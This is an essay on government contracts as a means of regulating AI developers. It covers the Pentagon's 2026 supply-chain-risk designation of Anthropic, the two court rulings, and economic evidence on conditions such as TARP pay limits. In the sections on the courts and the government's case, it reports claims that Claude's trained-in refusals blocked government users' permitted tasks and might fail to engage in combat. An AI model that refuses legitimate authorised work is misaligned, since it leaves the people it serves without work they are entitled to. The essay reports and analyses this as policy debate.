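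## Government contracts as a means of regulating AI developers

Congress is debating safety duties for AI developers, but federal agencies can already set terms for them through contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its Claude models, and the dispute reached two federal courts. The courts had to decide what the government may do when a supplier rejects its terms.

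### Customer or regulator

A city that buys buses can insist on wheelchair ramps. A manufacturer that refuses to install them loses that sale but can still sell its buses elsewhere. The federal government has much the same freedom as a buyer. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court compared it to a private business that decides whom to deal with and on what terms.

A purchase term starts to work like regulation when it covers conduct outside the contract. Wisconsin once refused to buy from any firm that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1986 because it used state purchasing to enforce labour law, which Congress had left to a federal board. Ten years later, for similar reasons, a federal appeals court struck down a presidential order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. Both rulings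 depended on a conflict with labour statutes, so they don't forbid every term that covers outside conduct. The Supreme Court's decision on the anti-prostitution pledge in AOSI makes a similar distinction for speech, between conditions that apply within the funded programme and conditions that reach beyond it.

A purchase also becomes regulation when the government punishes a refusal with more than the loss of the sale. Suppose a developer makes $10 million a year in profit from the Pentagon and $200 million from companies that also supply the Pentagon. If it would lose only the Pentagon's business by refusing a new term, it will refuse any term that costs more than $10 million a year. If the Pentagon also threatens to make its suppliers drop the developer, the developer will accept a term that costs almost $210 million a year.

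The permissive view of conditions can't justify that threat, because declining now leaves the firm worse off than before. The firm loses $200 million in business unrelated to the contract.

### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

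In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI.

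Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a statute for directing industry in the national interest, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

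The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky for the Pentagon to use and the second that it is too important to lose. Either would have made the consequences of refusal worse for Anthropic than losing a contract.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

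On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges under FASCSA must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
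| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it lets officials do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts |
| Ruling | Designation struck down in California on 27 August | Designation upheld in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one |

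### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government did not contest the second point, but on the first it argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin replied that Amodei had joined a public debate about how the government should use AI, and that a debate can be of great public concern even if it arises from contract negotiations.

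Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The Pentagon's written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

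The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term and said nothing in public. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", which would be unusual if he suspected the company of sabotage.

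#### The *Pickering* test

Lin also had to decide how much freedom the government has when it deals with its own suppliers. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising the board's handling of money in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court gave public employees much more protection than Holmes had given the policeman McAuliffe. Under the *Pickering* test, judges ask whether the employee spoke about a matter of public concern and whether the speech led to the punishment. If both are true, they weigh the speech against the employer's interest in running its operations well. In 1996 the Court extended the test to contractors, in the case of a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county commissioners.

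The *Pickering* test is easier on the government than ordinary free speech law, because employers need to manage their staff. Lin thought the test did not cover Anthropic's case. Ending a contract is something an employer or customer does, but the government had barred Anthropic from every federal agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. It had also made a public example of the company, which deters others through fear. She regarded these as uses of sovereign power, and the government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* covers only decisions to keep or end a contract.

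She reached the same result when she applied the test. The government's interest was in stopping Anthropic from secretly tampering with its models, but that interest could not explain a ban at agencies with no role in national security, let alone a boycott by private firms. The government did not defend the boycott and conceded that no statute authorised it.

When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Under the *Pickering* line of cases, the government cannot end a contract for that reason.

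#### Notice and the meaning of "adversary"

Anthropic also won on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Lin held that before making the designation, the government should have given the company the reasons for it and a chance to respond. Hearing from Anthropic earlier might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo wrongly warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. By the summer the government had dropped the claim about interference during operations, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model.

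Lin found that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law required. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and Michael wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

The judgment left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

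### The government's case

The Pentagon has good reasons not to want a supplier to limit what its software will do. Suppose software built on Claude helps defend a base against a swarm of drones and has 40 seconds to identify them and fire. If the model treats this as a forbidden autonomous attack and refuses, people on the base may die. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be useless in that situation. Elected officials and the generals who answer to them also have a better claim than a company to decide, within the law, how the country fights.

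The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) largely accepted this argument. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic admits training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

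Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He described the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during important operations (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

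The main legal question was what "manipulate" means in FASCSA. The statute covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that the word refers to malicious acts, as the words around it do. Katsas answered that people can manipulate things with good motives and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. RedState reports that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". He also thought that both courts could be right, since section 3252 mentions an adversary and FASCSA does not.

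Anthropic said the Pentagon could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way without labeling it a security threat. The court thought that giving the same reasons in an ordinary termination would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much, according to the National Law Review. It also accepted that the Pentagon could prefer ending the relationship outright to a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. It held that a hearing afterward satisfied due process because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

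That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the timetable. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. If it could safely run the model until late summer, it could probably have waited two weeks for a letter from Anthropic that would have corrected the mistake about remote shutdowns.

The evidence of refusals was also weaker than it sounds. In the incident the government cited most in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem when it found out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on such refusals even though Anthropic had later resolved them. Still, the Pentagon doesn't have to wait for a failure in combat, because a buyer can reasonably reject a product when it doubts the supplier.

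### Speech or a refused term?

The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Anthropic had called for AI regulation for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon went on negotiating after Amodei published his views on the limits of military AI.

The meeting of 24 February supports that reading. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term and did not ask it to stop talking. He made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, though the press had already covered the dispute for weeks. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), a law professor argues that a company's refusal to allow some uses of its product is not itself speech, however principled it is. He adds that Claude might differ from a physical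 machine because a language model is in a sense built out of expression.

Michael's memo gives both reasons, so the Pentagon probably had both. An unacceptable contract term is enough to explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but it can't explain why the government told private companies to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is much more convincing for those wider orders. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't cover them, because the court reviewed only the exclusion under FASCSA.

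The ruling in Washington may worry other suppliers more than a finding of retaliation against Anthropic for its speech would. Companies can protect themselves from that kind of retaliation by going to court. But if the government may treat a company's refusal of a contract term as a security risk, even companies that say nothing in public are exposed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent. She wrote that a contractor could now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted by MeriTalk. Because "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. Judges often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. Similarly, if a park sign forbids "knives, guns and other equipment", few people would think it covers a tennis racket.

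Henderson has the better argument, because every supplier shapes what its product will and won't do. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The statute also requires the head of an agency to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But the second requirement becomes easy to meet when a court accepts the wish for a clean break as a reason to reject milder measures.

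On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

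On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the rehearing petition, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the reading the government defends could apply to almost any software supplier. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

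### What the exclusion reaches

The FASCSA designation stands for now. It is narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced because it covers only what contractors use in their government work. A purchase rule can reasonably extend to subcontractors, because if the Pentagon doesn't trust a component, it has the same concern whether it buys the component directly or inside another company's product.

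In practice, it is hard to tell how far the rule reaches. The standard contract clause bars contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether that covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a defence project only indirectly. A contractor that uses one accounting system for all its customers can't easily remove Claude from its Pentagon work alone, so some may drop Anthropic altogether. A rule about defence purchases would then affect contractors' civilian work, although no official has ordered that.

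Before Lin blocked the orders in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth. Other developers would learn from this that refusing a contract term can cost many times what the contract pays.

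### A standard clause for civilian agencies

The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic directly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has drafted a standard clause for AI contracts that would settle similar questions in advance. The first version, from March 2026, included a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose.

Such a licence concerns what the government does with a product it has paid for, so it is an ordinary purchase term. Unlike a private negotiation, a standard clause also lets every supplier read the terms before bidding. But the licence would override a developer's usage policy wherever the policy is stricter than the law. Suppose a developer requires a human check before its model cuts off anyone's benefits, because the model wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claimants. If no law requires that check, an agency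 could skip it. If the agency then ran 500,000 honest claims through the model, 10,000 people could lose their benefits by mistake.

A licence to make certain requests of a model also doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. A model trained to refuse those requests will still refuse them after its developer signs the contract. To use the licence fully, the government would need a version without those refusals, so a term about how the government may use the model would become a term about how the developer trains it.

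The draft's "unbiased AI" duty concerns training from the start. It follows a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

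A government can reasonably want a model that gives its staff accurate and balanced summaries. If a contract requires this only of the version the government buys, the requirement resembles the conditions on family-planning grants in *Rust*, where the government decided what its own money paid for. But many developers sell much the same model to everyone. If a separate government version costs $30 million and sales to agencies bring in only $10 million of profit, a developer that wants to keep the agencies' business may change the model for all its customers. The requirement would then shape the answers that private citizens get on political subjects, and the government would have used its purchases to influence speech that it could not regulate directly.

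Whether a model counts as neutral depends largely on who judges it. Officials testing a model will usually agree on whether it invents court cases, but they will often disagree about whether its summary of a dispute over abortion is neutral. A developer that can lose a contract over a judgement of neutrality has a reason to guess what the current administration would like to read.

### Early access to new models

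Another executive order, issued in 2026, concerns government access to frontier models before their release. Developers take part voluntarily, but critics argue that the scheme is binding on companies that sell to the government.

The pressure to agree to a government request comes from the rest of the developer's relationship with the government. A developer with no federal customers can decline and lose nothing, but one that hopes to win a large defence contract next year has to consider how the officials who award it will react to a refusal. After the Anthropic dispute, it also knows that an agency can use a disagreement with a supplier as grounds to exclude it. Anthropic also had to promise early access to its new models before the Commerce Department would lift its June order.

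This doesn't make every request for access coercive. Companies often do favours for important customers, and a developer may want government experts to look for dangerous abilities that its own staff have missed. A scheme is meaningfully voluntary if declining doesn't reduce a developer's chance of winning contracts. The government could make that more believable by separating the officials who run the tests from those who award contracts, and by publishing its reasons when a company that declined loses a bid.

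Pressure through contracts also fails to reach developers that never sell to the government, even though one of them may have the more dangerous model. A law requiring tests before release would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the government.

The order and the Pentagon's demand both rely on the government's importance as a customer, but their likely effects on safety are very different. Early access under the order might let someone find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term would have removed two restrictions that a developer had adopted because it thought its model was unsafe for those uses. More conditions on AI companies therefore do not necessarily mean more safety. The Pentagon might argue that its term also improves safety, since a model that refuses at the wrong moment can get soldiers killed. But that argument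 has to be made for each use, and it is weak for mass surveillance, where a refusal rarely puts anyone in immediate danger.

| Term or measure | Does it reach beyond the purchase? | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" | No, unless the developer must retrain a model it sells to others | Removes the developer's own limits |
| Exclusion under FASCSA | Partly, through contractors' shared systems | Avoids refusals in combat, but discourages suppliers from setting limits |
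| Ban on all business with Anthropic | Yes | None that the government showed |
| "Unbiased AI" duty | Yes, if the developer changes its public model | Might improve accuracy, with little effect on severe risks |
| Early access before release | Yes, since it covers models for every customer | May reveal dangers in time to fix them |

### Tillipman's critique

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls this way of making policy regulation by contract and considers it a poor substitute for legislation. Officials and a company bargain over the rules, and the public has little say. The rules last only as long as the agreement does. If Anthropic had kept its ban on mass surveillance, the Pentagon could have bought a model from a rival without such a ban in its contract, and Americans would have been no better protected.

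Her criticism therefore applies to Anthropic's position as much as to the Pentagon's. A company's usage policy is a weak safeguard for civil liberties, because the company can change it whenever it needs the money. Anthropic also couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and had no technical means to enforce its policy on Claude Gov.

One reply is that an agency can change its standard contract terms in a few months, while Congress has spent more than a year on frontier AI bills without passing one. Agencies also can't avoid making some rules by contract. When the Pentagon buys a model, it has to agree with the supplier on who may use it and for what, and on who pays if it fails. A statute could never settle all of that in advance.

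Defenders can also point to procurement's own checks, though these mostly protect suppliers. Companies can comment on draft clauses, challenge unfair awards and sue for breach. Lin's judgment shows that a court will sometimes stop an agency that goes too far. But a person whose data the government feeds into a model isn't a party to the contract and usually can't sue to enforce it.

The replies work well for questions about the product, such as its price, security and failure rate, but badly for the question Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed, which is what the government may do to people with AI. "All lawful uses" leaves that question to the law, and Amodei complained that the law on surveillance is out of date. Congress could address this by limiting how agencies use AI to analyse Americans' data. The limit would apply whichever company supplied the model, and the Pentagon could accept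 it without giving any supplier a veto.

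## Whether conditions on public support achieve their purpose

When a government attaches a condition to a contract or grant, firms can decline the offer, accept it and change little, or bargain for easier terms. Economists have studied these responses among federal contractors and rescued banks, where many firms faced the same condition. The evidence on chip grants and patents comes from a few cases.

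### Hiring by federal contractors

From 1965 until January 2025, Executive Order 11246 required companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" against employment discrimination. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a yearly plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no work for the government. The plan compared the share of minority workers and women in each type of job with their share of the qualified people available locally, and set goals for closing any gap.

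Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, followed more than 100,000 large firms from 1973 to 2003, using the reports they file on the race and sex of their staff. She compared changes in a firm's workforce around the time it won a government contract with changes at firms that had none. Winning a contract raised the share of Black and Native American employees, mostly within four years, and these gains remained after firms stopped being contractors. Winning a contract did not raise the share of Hispanic or Asian employees, and the share of white women fell.

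Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, calculates that another researcher's estimates imply an immediate rise of less than 0.1 percentage points in the Black share of staff. He argues that her method understates the effect because it treats former contractors as unregulated firms, even if they still hire differently. Suppose Black workers make up 15 percent of staff at current and former contractors, and 14 percent at firms that never had a contract. If half of today's non-contractors are former contractors, non-contractors average 14.5 percent, so the comparison finds a gap of 0.5 percentage points, half the real effect of 1 point.

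Miller instead compared workplaces that became contractors with workplaces that never did, from 1978 to 2004. His main sample covered 36,030 workplaces that gained contractor status and later lost it. Before the first contract, the Black share of their staff followed the same trend as in the comparison group. It then rose by about 0.8 percentage points in five years, or one or two workers at an average-sized workplace. It rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, when the company no longer had to comply.

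Miller thinks employers had invested in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained recruiters and links with schools, and had little reason to abandon them afterwards. He can't rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers. Companies also choose whether to seek contracts, but the flat trend beforehand suggests they weren't already changing whom they hired. His sample leaves out companies that held contracts throughout, so we can learn little from it about permanent suppliers.

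In a later draft paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) linked federal contracts to workers' job records in 19 states from 2000 to 2014. They found that becoming a contractor had no detectable effect on the minority share of staff or of new hires. The largest increase consistent with their estimates was 0.653 percent, which would take a workplace from 20 percent minority staff to 20.13 percent. They also compared contractors above and below the $50,000 threshold for a written plan, and again found no detectable effect.

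Amano-Patiño and colleagues found no effect even at companies that fell well short of their local benchmark, which suggests that the rule didn't stop mattering just because contractors already met it. They blame weak enforcement. The office responsible audited about 1 percent of contractors a year and lost 28 percent of its staff between 2001 and 2010. Companies didn't change their hiring after an audit, so more audits of the same kind might have achieved little.

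The most severe penalty was exclusion from federal contracts. Miller reports that by 2001 the government had imposed it on only 43 of the more than half a million companies that had held contracts since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write a plan or hand over data. A company that did both therefore ran very little risk of exclusion, regardless of whom it hired.

President Trump revoked the rule in January 2025. His order, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025), requires contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programme that violates discrimination law. They must also agree that complying with that law is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them for fraud if the certification is false. A president needs only a day to reverse a condition made by executive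 order, but some of the condition's effects may last for years if Miller is right about recruitment.

### Banks that escaped the pay limits

In October 2008, the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress imposed much stricter limits on executive pay in February 2009, after many banks had taken the money. According to U.S. Congress (2011), pay at rescued firms was supposed to reflect taxpayers' need to recover their investment, the public's frustration, and the goal of financial stability.

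*Exiting TARP*, an audit by the programme's inspector general, reports that the original terms normally barred banks from repaying the money for three years. The February statute also removed that restriction. Nine of 17 large banks repaid soon after the government published new requirements for leaving the programme, according to HousingWire.

Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave the program in 2009. Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, found that concerns about pay led banks both to refuse the money and to return it. These studies have to separate the effect of pay from that of financial strength, since large, healthy banks may pay their executives more and can also repay sooner. Wilson and Wu found that banks with stronger capital and fewer troubled loans also left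 early. Testimony from one bank supports the pay explanation. A former Bank of America executive told investigators that the company did everything possible to escape the pay rules (Hyde 2012).

Hayward (2012) describes a study by Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch of 263 publicly traded banks that the government had approved for TARP. Thirty-five turned the money down, and banks that paid their chief executives more were more likely to do so. The banks that declined went on to lend just as much as those that accepted, and were just as strong financially. Carter thinks the pay limits may have deterred banks that didn't need help.

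The pay limits succeeded if their purpose was to reserve public money for weak banks. They worked less well as a way to change how bankers are paid, because they tended to miss the banks where pay was highest.

Firms that stayed could still pay their executives a great deal. According to the U.S. Treasury, the rules encouraged these firms to pay salaries in stock that executives had to hold long term and could not fully cash out until the firm repaid the government. Gonzalez (2012) reports that in 2009 the government's pay overseer approved $10.5 million for AIG's chief executive, including $3 million in cash, despite a general $500,000 cap on cash salaries. Paying in stock gives executives a good reason to help taxpayers get their money back, but a $10.5 million package was unlikely to calm public anger.

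Limits on pay also left banks free to decide how to use the money, so a government that wanted safer lending would have needed a condition on lending. Duchin (2012) compared approved banks with financially similar banks that the government had turned down. The approved banks did not lend significantly more, but they shifted towards riskier mortgages. Their approval rate for borrowers seeking large loans relative to their income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rate at the rejected banks.

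Banks also bargained over the terms of leaving TARP. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules* reports the inspector general's findings that regulators told large banks to raise new capital before repaying, but relaxed this demand to varying degrees when executives persisted. John Walsh, a senior bank regulator, replied that market conditions at the time required some flexibility, and that it had caused the banks no financial problems.

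### The sixth missed dividend

Another TARP condition changed behaviour more clearly. Banks owed the Treasury a dividend every quarter, and if a bank missed six, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) studied how banks behaved as they approached six missed payments. The figures below show the share of banks in each row that missed their next payment, where 1 means every bank did.

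| Payments already missed | Average increase by the next quarter |
|---|---|
| One, two or three | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Four | 0.64 |
| Five | 0.42 |
| Six | 0.77 |

Banks tried hardest to pay when one more missed payment would let the Treasury choose directors, and tried much less hard once it had that power. The Treasury could also send an observer to board meetings after the fifth missed payment, which may explain part of the change.

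Of the 162 banks that became eligible for a government director, 16 received one. Those 16 became more profitable and had fewer bad loans than similar banks in the programme. However, the Treasury chose which banks received directors, and it may have picked banks that were already likely to recover. Mücke and colleagues matched banks on observable characteristics, which doesn't fully rule out that possibility.

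This condition was better designed than the pay limits. Anyone could count the missed payments, and the penalty threatened the managers who decided whether to pay. A bank could avoid government directors by paying what it owed, whereas the easiest way to escape the pay limits was to leave the programme.

### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

American grants for chip factories came with more conditions than TARP funds did. A recipient could expand an existing advanced factory in China by no more than 5 percent over ten years, or an older type of factory by 10 percent. Child-care and profit-sharing terms applied to companies seeking more than $150 million, and the government's share of high returns could not exceed 75 percent of the grant.

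Intel won the largest grant, worth up to $7.86 billion, in November 2024. It had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to use the remaining $5.7 billion, and another $3.2 billion meant for secure military chips, to buy Intel shares. The two sides also rewrote the terms of the main grant.

| Term | November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | As Intel met project milestones | The remaining $5.7 billion at once |
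| The public's share of success | Part of any returns well above forecast | About 9.9 percent of Intel's shares |
| Government's right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion | Yes | Dropped |
| Ban on spending the money on dividends or buybacks | Yes | Kept |
| Limits on expansion in China | Yes | Kept |

The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. Such a purchase could dilute other shareholders, so they have a reason to keep the factories.

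Taxpayers have done well from the exchange so far. The government's $8.9 billion stake was worth as much as $61 billion before Intel's share price fell, and is now worth about $41 billion, according to Mint. The old profit-sharing term could have returned at most $5.9 billion on the main grant. Mazzucato and Rodrik's argument for sharing the gains from public risk fits this case well.

Congress provided the money to get factories built, and Intel's share price can rise without a new factory. In February 2025, Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031. By dropping the milestones, the government gave up its simplest way of withholding money if Intel delayed again. Keeping them would not have guaranteed a factory, since Intel was short of cash and might have missed them anyway.

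The government's shares in Intel also give it the conflict of interest that a stake in OpenAI would bring. Reclaiming $1 billion from Intel would reduce the value of those shares by about $100 million, which is a minor deterrent. Shutting Intel out of a market that accounted for a fifth of the company's value would reduce it by about $8 billion.

Mint counts 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term, totaling around $30 billion, that gave the government shares or rights that may become shares. They include at least 16 deals with companies in metals, minerals and natural resources, and stakes in nine quantum computing companies. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that many officials make deals but nobody manages the whole portfolio. Many of the deals have their own terms, so researchers can't compare thousands of firms under one rule as they did with contractors.

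### Patents the government could license to others

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the funding agency can "march in" and license the invention to someone else, for example if the owner isn't taking steps to bring it into use or isn't meeting a health or safety need. Between 1980 and the summer of 2025, no agency used this power.

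In 2010 patients asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to march in when Genzyme couldn't make enough Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare inherited disease. The NIH declined, partly because another manufacturer would have needed years to win approval for its own version. In 2023 it rejected a petition about Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that cost several times as much in the United States as in other rich countries. The NIH reasoned that the drug was already widely available, so the owner had brought the invention into use.

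The Biden administration proposed in December 2023 that agencies consider price when deciding whether to march in, but left office without adopting the proposal. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused Harvard of breaking the Act's rules and told it that his department was starting the march-in process over its federally funded patents. The Trump administration was already fighting Harvard over other matters, including its handling of antisemitism on campus, so the patents also gave the administration something to bargain with.

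Supporters of march-in rights argue that a power can influence companies even if no agency uses it. The case of missed dividends shows that this is possible, since banks changed their behaviour to avoid directors whom the Treasury rarely appointed. But a bank that had missed five payments knew exactly when the Treasury would gain the power to appoint them, while a drug company could see that the NIH had refused every petition to use march-in rights.

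Agencies often have reasons not to use their strongest penalties. The NIH needs companies to turn its research into drugs, and they may avoid federally funded inventions if they expect to lose the patents. A defence department that bans its only supplier of an aircraft part has to do without the part. An agency can more credibly threaten a penalty that would do it little harm, such as holding back a tenth of each payment until the supplier complies.

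### Who gains from a subsidy for AI

Public money may also end up with a company other than the one it was given to. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a subsidy for using AI. In its mathematical model, a developer sells access to its AI model to a second company, which adapts it into a product such as an assistant for hospitals. The government pays part of the fee for each use. The more the second company uses the AI model, the cheaper it becomes to adapt, which makes a rival's model less attractive later.

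The developer can charge a low fee at first, so that the product company gains experience and stays, or charge a high fee and earn more now. A subsidy increases use under either plan, but each additional use earns the developer more at the high fee, so the subsidy can make the developer switch to it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a subsidy of 0.5 per use leads the developer to charge 2.5 instead of 0.8. The product company then pays 2.0 per use after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it.

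In that case the developer also shares less of the information that makes its model easy to adapt. Its profit rises, but the product company and its users are worse off, even before counting the cost to taxpayers. This happens only when experience with one model is moderately important. When it is less important, the subsidy can instead lead the developer to share everything. Both developers, the product company and its users then gain, though perhaps by less than the subsidy costs.

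Xu and colleagues say they are not claiming that the established developer captures all public spending. Their result is theoretical and assumes that the developer chooses between two fixed fees. It concerns payments for using AI, so it doesn't directly apply to grants for building data centres. They mention a study of American housing in which more generous vouchers raised rents but improved the homes little, but they don't treat it as evidence for their result.

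If a subsidy works this way, a government that attaches duties only to the product company may burden a firm that the subsidy has left worse off. The government could instead refuse to subsidise the use of any model whose developer raises its fee. But the developer might respond by sharing less information, much as a utility with regulated profits may build more than it needs. A condition might have to cover both the fee and the information, and the paper leaves open whether that would work.

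### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The leading AI developers resemble the strong banks that refused TARP or left it. They can raise very large sums privately, and their federal contracts are small compared with their revenue. If a government attaches an expensive safety duty to a small benefit, the developers that accept will mostly be the ones that need the benefit. The public lost little when healthy banks refused public money, because those banks were safe without it, but a well-funded developer that refuses a safety duty may have the most dangerous model.

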